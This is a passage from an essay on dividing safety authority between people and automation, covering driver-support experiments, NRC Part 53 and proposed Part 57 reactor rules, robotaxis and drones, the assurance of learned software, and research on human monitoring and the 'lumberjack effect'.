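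*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared drivers with no support, an audible warning and automatic action in a moving-base simulator. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) gives the numbers for what is probably the same experiment, since the conditions match and the paper credits Nagai with helping to collect the data.

Ten students aged 21 to 24 drove round a simulated motorway at about 80 km/h while answering a spoken sum every three seconds. The sums distracted them enough to make them worse at anticipating traffic. In some places a closure ahead forced them to leave their lane just as a faster car approached in their blind spot. In others the overtaking lane was closed, and a car cut in ahead of them and braked sharply. The automatic system used hard protection against unsafe lane changes, cancelling the driver's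 steering, and applied emergency braking when the car cut in.

In a further experiment, the same team replaced hard protection with soft protection (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008, *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*). Itoh reports the crashes in four lane-change situations, with ten trials of each kind of support in each situation.

| Situation and automatic response | Crashes without support | Crashes with a warning | Crashes with automatic action |
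|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in and brakes; emergency braking | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Unsafe lane change; hard protection | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Four lane-change situations; soft protection | 18 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Both kinds of support clearly helped with lane changes in the 2006 data. In the braking scenario, only automatic braking was significantly better than no support. All ten students drove without support first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

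The three crashes under hard protection are hard to reconcile with the theory. If the computer never errs, the formula for hard protection gives a probability of 1, and Inagaki and Sheridan say the computer in their experiments made no errors. The simulated protection must have differed from the model in some way, perhaps by starting too late. With 20 trials, the difference between one crash and three could easily be chance, but the experiment doesn't show that hard protection worked better than a warning.

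The soft-protection results are more favourable to automatic action. In the hardest situation, all ten unaided drivers crashed, four crashed with a warning and none crashed with soft protection. But two crashes occurred outside that situation despite the stiffened wheel. Itoh suggests that a driver felt the resistance, mistakenly attributed it to a vehicle visible in the mirror, and so kept steering into the path of another vehicle in the blind spot.

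Drivers also rated each kind of support on a ten-point scale. They found warnings and automatic braking equally acceptable. For lane changes, they rated warnings and hard protection as similarly effective but found hard protection significantly less acceptable. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that automatic action was preferable for braking and that a warning was preferable for lane changes.

There are two explanations for the drivers' resistance, and they suggest different remedies. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but dislike one that forbids what they want to do. If so, drivers would object to hard protection even if the system explained it, and soft protection is the natural remedy. Inagaki and colleagues, however, reported in 2007 that drivers accepted the system's interventions as long as these couldn't surprise them. If surprise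 is the problem, it might be enough for the machine to announce what it is about to do. Inagaki had already proposed this arrangement, calling it level 6.5 because it falls between giving the person time to veto an action and informing them afterwards. The ratings are consistent with both explanations, because blocked steering was both a prohibition and a surprise.

More importantly, the simulated computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver. The students who disliked hard protection had experienced no false interventions, and people who had would presumably like it less. The students' acceptance of automatic braking is weaker evidence for the same reason. In the worked example, false brakings outnumber correct ones by more than ten to one, and nobody in these experiments used a system with so many false brakings.

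### Are the errors independent?

The formulas multiply probabilities because they assume that the computer's check of the traffic and its check of the driver fail independently. This assumption may be wrong, since one faulty processor could disrupt both checks, but it makes little difference in the braking example. If the computer is right about the traffic 95% of the time and about the driver 99% of the time, it is right about both 94.05% of the time if the errors are independent, and between 94% and 95% of the time however they are related.

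When a false warning requires two errors at once, its frequency depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose the driver has no intention of changing lanes and the next lane is clear, but the computer wrongly infers an intention 5% of the time and wrongly sees a danger 1% of the time. If these errors are independent, they coincide in 0.05% of cases, and Inagaki and Sheridan call this kind of failure negligible. But if the same fault causes both errors, they could coincide in up to 1% of cases, 20 times as often. This increase would hardly matter for silent protection, but it could cause a warning system to issue a great many pointless warnings.

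A more serious problem is that the computer and the driver may fail together, because fog, spray and low sun can impair a camera as well as a driver's eyes. The formulas use the computer's overall success rate, but they should use its success rate when the driver has failed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 unsafe encounters happen in clear weather, where the computer detects 99% of them, and 20 in fog, where it detects 79%. Its overall rate is still 95%. Now suppose that drivers fail to react in 5% of the clear encounters and half of the foggy ones. Of the 14 encounters in which they fail, 10 are in fog, so the computer detects only about 85% of the hazards that drivers miss. The probability that automatic braking prevents an accident drops from 0.941 to about 0.84. A designer who tests the computer only on a representative sample of traffic would therefore overestimate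 its value as a backup. A radar that works in fog would be more useful to a driver than its average accuracy suggests.

The driver's response to a warning can also change. In the worked example, about 91% of warnings are false (989 of 1,083). Drivers who learn this may ignore warnings or respond half-heartedly, so an increase in P("U"|S) would tend to reduce P(IA|warning). This strengthens the case for automatic action, which doesn't depend on the driver's trust.

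Support can also change how people drive before anything goes wrong. Itoh reports that in experiments, some drivers who received early collision warnings no longer braked when the situation looked dangerous but waited for the alarm. When the alarm failed to sound, they braked significantly later. The model starts from the driver's failure to act, so it does not account for the possibility that the system makes such failures more common. Itoh and Inagaki tried setting the alarm to each driver's usual braking time. Distracted drivers then kept roughly their normal timing, and in the most severe test they had 3 rear-end collisions in 200 trials, compared with 10 without an alarm. An earlier alarm prevented all the collisions but was more likely to change how people braked.

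Japanese regulators worried about the same effect with automatic braking. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) reports that they were cautious about systems that could replace the driver, and that manufacturers offered emergency braking to reduce collision damage, not to avoid collisions. Inagaki thought there was less reason to worry about emergency braking than about cruise control. People use cruise control every day, learn to trust it and can turn their attention to something else while it works. They rarely see emergency braking operate, and relying on it frees only a few seconds. The argument is plausible, but it concerns drivers' incentives, and Inagaki offers no data on how drivers with emergency braking behave. He acknowledges that people sometimes trust a system without evidence that it deserves trust.

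### The rejected take-off

Inagaki applied the same approach to a decision that airline crews make within seconds. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot must either stop on the remaining runway or take off on the remaining power. Before each take-off, the crew calculates a decision speed, V1. They can stop safely below V1 but should continue above it, because the aircraft may otherwise run off the end of the runway. The pilot normally makes this decision, and pilots have sometimes overrun the runway after rejecting take-offs they should have continued.

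His probability model compares the risks of leaving the decision to the pilot with those of automating it. He concluded that neither the pilot nor the automation should always have authority, and that it should shift between them according to the situation. A fixed rule does badly because the time available to decide varies. If the engine fails at low speed, the pilot has time to check whether the failure is real and to consider anything the sensors have missed, and stopping is still easy. If it fails just below V1, the decision speed, the aircraft may pass that speed while the pilot hesitates. An automatic system could act at once, but if its engine-failure signal is false, it will needlessly reject a take-off at high speed.

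Designers can also save time by improving the display instead of shifting authority. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which a display giving an explicit "Go" or "Abort" message after an engine failure improved decisions while leaving the human in authority. A designer should compare automatic action with the best available advice, not with an ordinary alarm that leaves the pilot to work out what to do. In the driving model, a better display raises P(IA|warning) and so reduces the benefit of having the machine take over.

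Automation can also help pilots finish an action they have already chosen. In 1995 a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, was about to hit a mountain when its ground proximity warning sounded. The crew pulled up and applied full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that they had extended to descend. Inagaki cites the view that the aircraft would have cleared the terrain if a computer had retracted them automatically. A computer could have inferred from the full thrust that the pilots wanted to climb. Such a system would have taken a little authority from the crew in order to carry out their own decision.

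### The first minutes of a nuclear accident

Nuclear engineers use a simpler version of the same idea. They divide authority in advance, according to how soon action is needed, instead of having a computer determine whether the operators have failed to act.

Safety analysts calculate how quickly each accident would develop. If a safety function has to operate within a set period, automatic equipment must start it, and the analysts may not assume that an operator will. In German practice, this period is the first 30 minutes. Other countries have used shorter periods or required the designer to justify one. The delay gives operators time to read the alarms, work out what has happened and find the right procedure before they have to act. They can normally still start a protective action by hand before the period ends.

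A related rule in IEEE Standard 603, which United States regulations apply to nuclear safety systems, requires a protective action to continue to completion once it has begun, whether a person or the automation started it. Afterwards, an operator must take deliberate action to return the system to normal. One reason for the rule is that a protective action can remove the signal that triggered it. Cooling water may bring a reading back within its normal range long before the plant is safe, and equipment that stopped at that point might leave the action unfinished or keep switching on and off.

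The standard allows designers to provide for deliberate intervention by operators, so running to completion is not quite the same as hard protection. In some systems, operators can stop a pump that the automation has started. In others, the action finishes too quickly for intervention to be useful. Control rods, for example, fall into a reactor by gravity in only a few seconds.

In terms of the driving model, these rules remove the check on the operator, so P("NA"|NA) disappears from the formula. They also apply where a false intervention does much less harm than the accident it might have prevented. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs the owner electricity sales and puts some stress on equipment, and designers make such shutdowns rarer by requiring several separate sensors to agree. The odds are seldom so favourable for automation in a car, where unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end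 collision.

A fixed period is weak because it depends on the accidents that designers have analysed. If the plant does something they didn't expect, an operator may understand the problem in five minutes and have a good reason to interrupt the automatic response. Another may be just as confident after five minutes and be wrong. Making intervention possible but deliberate lets the first operator act while giving the second a little longer to notice the mistake.

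## The view that safety should not depend on the operator

When automatic protection lasts only for a fixed period, the safety analysis still relies on a competent crew afterward. Some engineers would go further and build plants that stay safe whatever the operators do. A disagreement between the operator and the automation might then interrupt the electricity supply, but it wouldn't affect whether anyone was harmed.

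On this view, if a plant can handle any accident without relying on operators to act correctly, and no credible human error can defeat its protection, the operators' skill and alertness no longer limit its safety. Designers also no longer have to keep people ready for an emergency that almost never comes, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

A rough calculation shows why the condition about errors matters. Suppose that something dangerous happens at a plant f times a year. Each time, the equipment fails with probability e, the operator omits a necessary action with probability h, and the operator disables working protection with probability c. If any of these failures causes an accident and all three are unlikely, then

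accidents per year ≈ f × (e + h + c)

With invented values of f = 0.1, e = 0.00001, h = 0.001 and c = 0.0001, the plant has an accident about once in 9,000 years. A redesign that no longer needs the operator's action removes h and lowers the rate to about once in 91,000 years, but operator interference causes ten of every eleven remaining accidents. Also protecting the equipment from the operators removes c and lowers the rate to once in a million years.

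At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut it back because a misleading water-level reading made them think the system was too full.

### Two classes of reactor

The United States wrote this argument into its reactor rules in 2026. In March, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed Part 53, a licensing framework for all types of reactor, more than a year before its legal deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The framework is optional and took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*).

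Part 53 normally lets an applicant rely on human actions to meet the safety criteria. Under *Design and Analysis Requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the design must meet those criteria "when combined with corresponding human actions and programmatic controls". But the eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* also defines a class of plant that cannot rely on those actions. A plant is a self-reliant-mitigation facility if the NRC finds, when it approves the operating licence, that the design meets five criteria. Every other plant under Part 53 is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility.

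| | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| May the safety analysis count on operator actions? | Yes | No |
| Who handles the controls? | Individually licensed operators, under senior operators | Generally licensed reactor operators |
| What must the staffing plan achieve? | Enough qualified operators to maintain the safety functions | Continual monitoring, with somebody responsible at all times |
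| Do operators face special medical requirements? | Yes | No |
| Can an operator shut the reactor down at once? | Yes | Yes |

The five criteria appear in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. In plainer words, they are:

- **(a)(1)** The plant meets the rule's safety performance criteria, which include limits on radiation dose, without counting on human action to mitigate an event.
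- **(a)(2)** A systematic study of what could go wrong, how often and with what consequences shows that the plant also meets the criteria for the events analysed there without human action.
- **(a)(3)** The function allocation leaves no function required for safety dependent on a credited human action.
- **(a)(4)** The plant responds to events using only features that credible human errors can't disable, whether somebody does the wrong thing (commission) or fails to do the right one (omission). Equipment failures must not credibly require anyone to operate the plant by hand.
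- **(a)(5)** Defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection in case one fails, needs no important human action.

Most of these criteria concern whether the plant needs someone to take the right action, and only (a)(4) also covers the effects of a wrong one. Without it, a plant could qualify because water circulates naturally through its core, even if an operator could stop the flow by closing a valve.

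Paragraph (a)(4) covers human errors in general, so designers have to consider mistakes by people other than the operator. For example, a technician might leave a cooling valve locked shut after maintenance. A designer could prevent the reactor from starting while the valve is locked shut, or remove the valve. The rule permits both, because a safety feature may either have engineered protection against human failures or work through inherent characteristics.

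It is less clear how much software can contribute. In a public comment, Tom Gurdziel suggested adding "digital software/controls" to the approaches that (a)(4) names. The NRC (2026) refused because the criterion is meant to secure highly robust protection against human error. But it told another commenter, Romney Duffey, that applicants could decide whether to meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or another method. The two answers are compatible if software can count as engineered protection once an applicant has shown that it is robust enough. Gurdziel's wording might have let an applicant qualify merely by having software.

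### How long the plant must look after itself

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American industry's trade association, wanted to limit how long a plant must stay safe without operator intervention. It suggested seven days as a first layer of defence in depth, and also proposed 72 hours, warning that few plants could meet a requirement with no limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined to set a time limit. Under its criteria, a plant must instead reach a defined end state without credited human action. The criteria do not cover what people do after that.

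Whether a plant reaches a stable end state without help is a better test than how long it can go without help. A plant that overheats on the eighth day still needs an operator, while one that settles into a stable condition after two days does not. But how strict the test is depends on which end state the applicant and the NRC accept.

The NRC was more flexible about operator actions that aren't required for safety. One commenter read the draft of (a)(5) as requiring every layer of defence in depth to be independent of people, and proposed requiring one such layer for each safety function instead. The NRC didn't adopt that proposal, but it changed the wording so that only *important* human actions disqualify a plant. It said it didn't want to discourage operators from contributing to defence in depth.

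### The operator who remains

A self-reliant plant must still have licensed people at its controls. An early NRC draft of Part 53 provided for "certified operators", whom the NRC would not license. The final rule replaced them with "generally licensed reactor operators". The regulation itself licenses anyone who holds the job and meets its conditions, so nobody applies for an individual licence. The plant's owner reports the operators' names to the NRC each year.

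The law may partly explain the change. When a company asked the NRC to accept operators certified by plant owners, the NRC replied that the Atomic Energy Act requires it to set uniform conditions for licensing operators. A plant could therefore have a licensed operator because the law requires one, even if its safety analysis doesn't.

eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* sets out what the plant must enable this operator to do. The operator must be able to receive data about the reactor, including what is needed to assess an emergency, and to send out operations and maintenance staff promptly. The operator must also be able to carry out any duties under the emergency plan immediately and start a shutdown at once. The staffing plan must provide enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually and to keep somebody responsible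 for the facility at all times.

A plant can be continually monitored without somebody always being on site. The NRC said that self-reliant plants may or may not be continuously staffed. NEI had asked for a way to run several remote plants from one control centre, and the NRC replied that an operator could hold a licence for plants in different places if one company owned the plants and employed the operator.

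Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a generally licensed operator must also directly supervise changes to the reactor core, including fuel loading, and can't have other duties at the same time. Reactors that refuel while running are an exception.

The rules on following demand let automation do more. A plant may change its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as instructions from the electricity grid, if something can immediately reject any that might challenge safe operation. The owner can give this job to an operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with more cautious limits than the reactor would otherwise need.

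Another provision keeps a human in authority. In an emergency, a plant's owner may break a licence condition if doing so is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate action within the licence is apparent. At a self-reliant plant, a generally licensed operator must approve the departure first. The safety analysis can't be based on that approval, so the plant's safety in foreseen accidents doesn't depend on it. But if events don't follow the analysis, the rule gives the operator the kind of discretion Billings valued.

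### Why keep a shutdown command?

If safety needs no operator action, it is not obvious why the operator must be able to shut the reactor down. The proposed rule required this ability at self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that the rule had no such requirement for interaction-dependent plants, whose operators might also work off site. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement to them, but did not explain in its reply why self-reliant plants should have it.

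The best justification for a shutdown command is that the analysis could be wrong. The five criteria cover only the events that analysts considered and the errors they judged credible. Duffey objected in his comments that risk assessments have limited capabilities and incomplete scenarios, and the NRC answered that it would judge each applicant's defence in depth individually. A shutdown command lets people respond to some of what the analysts missed. It's also useful when the public is in no danger, for instance if a pump is about to fail or a worker is trapped near moving machinery.

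The command adds little risk because it works in one direction. An operator can stop a reactor that the automation would have kept running, but under (a)(4) no credible error may disable the protection the plant needs. Final safety authority is therefore divided between the operator, who can stop the reactor, and the plant's protection, which can prevent the operator from continuing into danger. A pilot can't have the same arrangement because an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a reactor shutdown.

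Shutting down ends the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat as its radioactive products decay. If natural cooling failed in some unforeseen way, the operator would need more than a shutdown command. An unnecessary shutdown could also harm a remote settlement that relied on the plant for all its heat in winter. These are reasons to design the command carefully, especially if it travels over a long-distance link, but they don't outweigh the case for having it.

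### Who wanted more rules and who wanted fewer

The NRC received 152 submissions on its October 2024 proposal and identified 915 comments in them. In the comments on staffing and human factors, commenters mostly asked the agency to require less, although some wanted stricter rules for the new class of operator.

NEI argued that Part 53, like the older Part 50, should require a human factors programme without prescribing its contents. It feared that writing today's methods into regulation would keep companies from adopting better ones until the rule changed. The NRC kept the requirements. Its reviewers know how people run existing plants, but a new design might have no traditional control room, or might give the operator other jobs around the site. The NRC told another commenter that even an excellent alarm display could then fail because the operator was too far away to hear it.

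Hybrid Power Technologies, a company that filed dozens of submissions, called the scope of the human factors requirements "astoundingly excessive" and later proposed deleting the section. It also complained that the rules focused too heavily on reactor operators when future plants would be automated. The NRC replied that the issue was whether the plant relied on the operator for safety, not how autonomous it was. That distinction is right, because a highly automated plant can still need a person in an emergency that its automation can't handle.

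The same company wanted more regulation of one human role, and asked the NRC to require a manager on every shift with authority over all operations. It argued that the causes of early nuclear accidents reflected how hard plants were to manage. The NRC considered the proposed requirement too restrictive.

The New York State Energy Research and Development Authority opposed the new class of operator. It wanted licences and medical standards similar to those for other reactor operators. The NRC replied that the new operators do hold a licence, and that their medical standards could be lower because they have no role in fulfilling safety functions. They must still meet fitness-for-duty requirements. The authority also worried that states and the public would struggle to follow staffing plans specific to each plant. The NRC answered that the plans would be publicly available.

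Another commenter asked why operators of self-reliant plants should have to meet the rule's simulator requirements, arguing that the ordinary training rules for plant staff ought to be enough if no safety function depends on the operators. The NRC disagreed, because those rules don't require it to approve the training programme, and it needs that approval to ensure uniform licensing conditions. This reason answers the legal question better than the safety question, since it doesn't show that a simulator would make a self-reliant plant safer.

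NEI doubted that the new licence would save much effort. The NRC responded that the licence requires no medical checks or individual applications, and cited an estimate that it would save a facility about $2 million. The NRC agreed to one of NEI's other requests and dropped a requirement to state how many people would perform support tasks such as maintenance.

NEI also wanted the NRC to stop requiring engineering expertise on every shift and to accept people without a four-year degree. The NRC said the engineer could be off site, provided the operators could get help. It still required a degree or a professional engineer's licence, because situations can arise that neither training nor procedures cover. Self-reliant plants have to meet this requirement too. The NRC has therefore reduced its reliance on human action in accidents it can analyse, but it still requires human knowledge to be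 available in case something else happens.

### A simpler rule for microreactors

On 24 April 2026, the NRC announced another proposed framework, Part 57, for very small reactors and others with comparable risks. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that licensing could take six months to a year. The comment period ended on 15 June.

National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes two entry criteria that applicants would have to meet. An accident could expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years. The reactor could contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium. This limit reduces the amount of material that could be released, and the NRC intends it to favour designs whose leftover heat is easier to remove. The NRC also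 asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation.

In *Part 57*, a sceptical blog post, Devanney says the proposal includes a class of "operator independent" plants. A plant would qualify if it could keep the dose outside the site boundary below 10 millisieverts (1 rem) without operator action. Generally licensed operators could run it, possibly with nobody on site. As Devanney describes it, the test covers only whether the plant needs an operator. If the NRC adopts this test, the plant will also need protection against operators' mistakes, as (a)(4) requires under Part 53.

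The entry criteria show why microreactors suit this approach better than larger plants do. A designer can make operators unnecessary by improving the protection, but also by limiting the harm the plant could do if the protection failed.

### Cars and drones

A robotaxi such as Waymo's carries passengers with nobody in the driving seat. Remote assistants can advise it or give it permission to proceed, but the vehicle still drives itself. If it loses the connection, it has to stop safely without their help. A well-designed robotaxi can therefore meet the condition that no emergency requires a person to act correctly.

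Protecting the car from human error is harder. A remote assistant might wrongly confirm that a junction is clear. If the car gives that answer priority over its own sensor data, it could drive into traffic. A designer could guard against this by letting the assistant suggest a route but not cancel the car's collision avoidance. That would come closer to (a)(4), although the car would still share the road with drivers and pedestrians whose mistakes its designer can't prevent.

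Stopping is also less reliable as a safe state for a car. A reactor that has shut down and is cooling naturally can remain in that state, but a car that stops in a tunnel or on a railway crossing may be in more danger than before. The automation has to find a good place to stop, which it can only do if it can still detect and interpret the car's surroundings.

In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The aircraft would do most of the flying, and people would give it simplified commands. Operating companies would appoint supervisors and flight coordinators, who would not need individual pilot certificates. Like the general licence in Part 53, this would move much of the responsibility for qualifying people from the regulator to the organisation that employs them.

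But an aircraft that loses all power comes down. The proposal therefore also limited a drone's weight and set conditions for flights over populated areas, which reduces the harm a crash could do, much as limiting fuel does for a microreactor. Even if the pilot has no duty to avoid collisions, the drone still needs sensors, software and shared traffic information to avoid other aircraft.

### Physics, logic and learned behaviour

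A system can stay safe without operator action through its physical characteristics, logic that engineers have written, or software that has learned its behaviour from data. Each requires different evidence of safety.

| What protects the system | Example | Main evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Heat makes a reactor core expand and weakens the chain reaction | Established physics and tests on a real plant | Changes in the plant, such as blocked cooling channels |
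| Engineered logic | A circuit releases the control rods above a set temperature | Inspection of the rules, and tests of each condition | A wrong rule or a fault shared by every copy |
| Learned software | A neural network identifies pedestrians in camera images | Results from large samples of cases | Situations that are rare in the samples or absent from them |

Physical protection is the easiest to demonstrate. In April 1986, engineers at EBR-II, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, switched off the main coolant pumps at full power after disabling the automatic shutdown. The core heated up and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died down without damaging the fuel. One such test is informative because the same physics will apply next time, but it is less informative about a larger core, or about the same plant after 30 years of wear.

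The NRC has also completed a rule that makes it easier for commercial applicants to use earlier government authorisations of demonstration reactors. Relying on an earlier authorisation makes sense for claims about physical behaviour if the commercial plant closely copies the demonstration plant. The authorisation would be weaker support for a claim that human errors can't disable the protection, because a commercial plant may have different maintenance procedures and staff.

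Reviewers can check each rule in engineered logic against what the designer intended. A shutdown system may only need to compare a few measurements with fixed limits, so testers can check how it behaves on both sides of each limit. Several independent channels protect against a broken sensor or circuit, but not against a wrong limit that every channel shares. Reviewers won't find that mistake by checking that the circuit follows its specification. The autothrottle on the Boeing near Amsterdam also responded as designed, but to a false height reading.

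Learned software is different because nobody has written a complete rule for, say, recognising a pedestrian. Reviewers can inspect the training data and the program, but they have to rely heavily on how often the software succeeds in tests. If it passes N independent and representative tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands would therefore take about 30,000 successes in a row.

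That may be practical in a simulator, but measuring the rate of rare accidents on real roads takes far more evidence. A developer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show in this way that a car caused less than one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the overall death rate on American roads. The developer would probably update the software several times during those miles, and each update would raise the question of how much of the earlier mileage still counted. The sample could also lack heavy snow or an unusual vehicle. These problems help explain why EASA, in 2024, would not initially accept machine learning at its two most demanding assurance levels.

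Designers can avoid giving learned software final safety authority by putting a simpler system above it. A learned controller might adjust a reactor's output for efficiency while an independent circuit shuts the reactor down at a fixed temperature. The circuit would still work if the controller made a bad decision, and reviewers could concentrate on the circuit. This approach works when a few measurements are enough to identify danger. A car has no comparable measurement. Its backup, like its main software, must distinguish a child from a shadow, and a rule simple enough to inspect completely may not be able to do that.

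## Can a person usefully monitor automation that has authority

A self-reliant reactor must have an operator monitoring it at all times, although its safety analysis includes no task for that operator in an accident. A robotaxi company may pay people to watch cars that can stop safely without them. Whether monitoring is a good use of a person depends on what the person is supposed to do after noticing something.

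One purpose of monitoring is to intervene, by overriding the automation or taking over its work. Another is to notice when the system has left the conditions its designers planned for, as when a drone flies into a kind of icing that nobody tested. This is useful even if the monitor can't help that drone, because somebody can still ground the others. A monitor can also keep a record or call for help, such as a repair crew.

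| Arrangement | Monitoring to intervene | Noticing unplanned conditions | Recording or calling for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automation advises | Essential, since nothing happens until the operator acts | Essential, since the operator must know when to distrust the advice | Useful |
| It acts, and the operator can override it | Useful if there is time | Useful, often as the reason for an override | Useful |
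| It acts, and the operator cannot override it | Impossible while the protection acts, though possible before and after | Useful if somebody can change what happens next | Useful |
| Safety needs no operator action | Unnecessary in the accidents analysed; a shutdown command covers some others | Useful, and usually less urgent | Useful |

Monitoring tasks also differ in how much time they allow. Someone who takes five minutes to notice a fault is too slow to take over a car's steering but may be quick enough to call an engineer. Most experiments test whether people can take over, so poor performance in them doesn't show that monitoring is useless for other purposes.

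### Watching for something rare

Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, began the experimental study of monitoring because wartime radar operators were missing submarines on long patrols. In the test he published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second. They had to press a key whenever it moved two steps at once, which happened about a dozen times each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance declined only slightly after that.

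Mackworth's watchers had no expertise to draw on and nothing else to look at, so their task was a poor model of control-room work. But his signals were far more common than failures of good automation. If a system fails once in 10,000 hours, an operator who watches it for 1,800 hours a year will see a failure about every five and a half years. Shorter shifts would reduce fatigue, but the operator would still reasonably expect each day to be uneventful.

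Researchers call it complacency when people check automation less often than they should because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while automation monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. People who only had to watch the gauges did well.

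Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. This suggests that a designer should be wary of giving a monitor other work, though doing so is tempting when nothing happens for years. The findings also make "complacency" a slightly unfair word, because someone with several tasks has good reason to spend less time on the one that almost never needs attention, even if this looks careless when that task does need it.

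### When the automation stops working

More automation is expected to improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but leave people worse off when it fails. Christopher Wickens, who helped to develop the four-stage scheme of automation, called this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base this claim on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when the machine does more of a given stage of the work or takes over later stages, such as choosing and carrying out an action.

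The analysts ranked the versions of the automation within each experiment by degree of automation and compared that ranking with the ranking of the results. The correlation between the two, Kendall's tau, is +1 if a higher degree of automation always goes with a higher score and −1 if it always goes with a lower one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
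| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness, or knowing what is going on | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the expected trade-off, but individual experiments varied. Five of the 11 that measured situation awareness found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

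Six experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected an action. They showed a much steeper trade-off between normal performance (a correlation of +0.68) and performance after a failure (−0.90). One explanation is that people stay more aware of what a system is doing if they have to choose the next action. However, the published table suggests that the −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, both by researchers who later worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary between analysing and choosing may well matter, but this evidence is weak support for a design rule.

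Ranks also don't show the size of the effect. A correlation of −0.34 could mean that people recovered two seconds later or that half of them never recovered. The analysts had to treat any statistically insignificant difference as a tie, which makes small experiments look like evidence of no effect. Also, 14 of the 18 experiments used students, because few results from working professionals were available.

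The meta-analysis is most relevant to automation that people can override or replace, because it measured failure performance by how well people did the job by hand after the automation broke down completely. Nobody takes over from hard protection in that way, and a self-cooling reactor leaves no emergency cooling task to take over.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the trade-off applies to professionals in realistic settings. In their presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they re-examined four simulator studies from a nuclear research programme based at Halden, Norway, and described how they had lost confidence in the trade-off.

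In the 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. An expert on the plant pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track, and researchers also used video, simulator logs and interviews. They identified 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop and 127 in which they were not. Plant experts analysed the 17, and Jamieson and Skraaning then concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. Because the study also varied the displays, staffing and scenario difficulty, it was more a search for the problem than a controlled test of its cause.

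An experiment at the French utility EDF found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but found no effect on workload, situation awareness or the response to failures. However, the participants worked alone and could ignore the computerised procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning describe most of them as engineers, although a table in their presentation lists them as licensed operators.

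The main evidence is a 2002 experiment, published in full in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed crews tested a plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During the test, a valve failed to close. With more automation, crews responded no worse to the fault, and their measured situation awareness rose.

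The operators themselves, however, rated cooperation with the automation as worse when there was more of it, and reported more of the difficulties of being out of the loop. The statistical evidence for both effects was stronger than for the rise in situation awareness, which only just reached significance (p = 0.05). The 2018 presentation counted the ratings as support for the lumberjack effect.

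### Was the nuclear experiment a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues objected that the valve was part of the plant, not the automation. The procedure system never broke down, so it could have helped the crews deal with the valve. To test the trade-off, they argued, the experiment should have made the procedure system unavailable or had it give wrong advice. They are right about what their model predicts. But operators also monitor automation to catch faults in the equipment it controls, and the experiment suggests that more automation need not make them worse at that.

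Their criticism of the situation-awareness measure is more damaging. The questionnaire asked operators which plant readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that no measure of situation awareness has been sufficiently validated for process control. That may excuse their choice, but the questionnaire still didn't measure whether operators knew the state of the plant.

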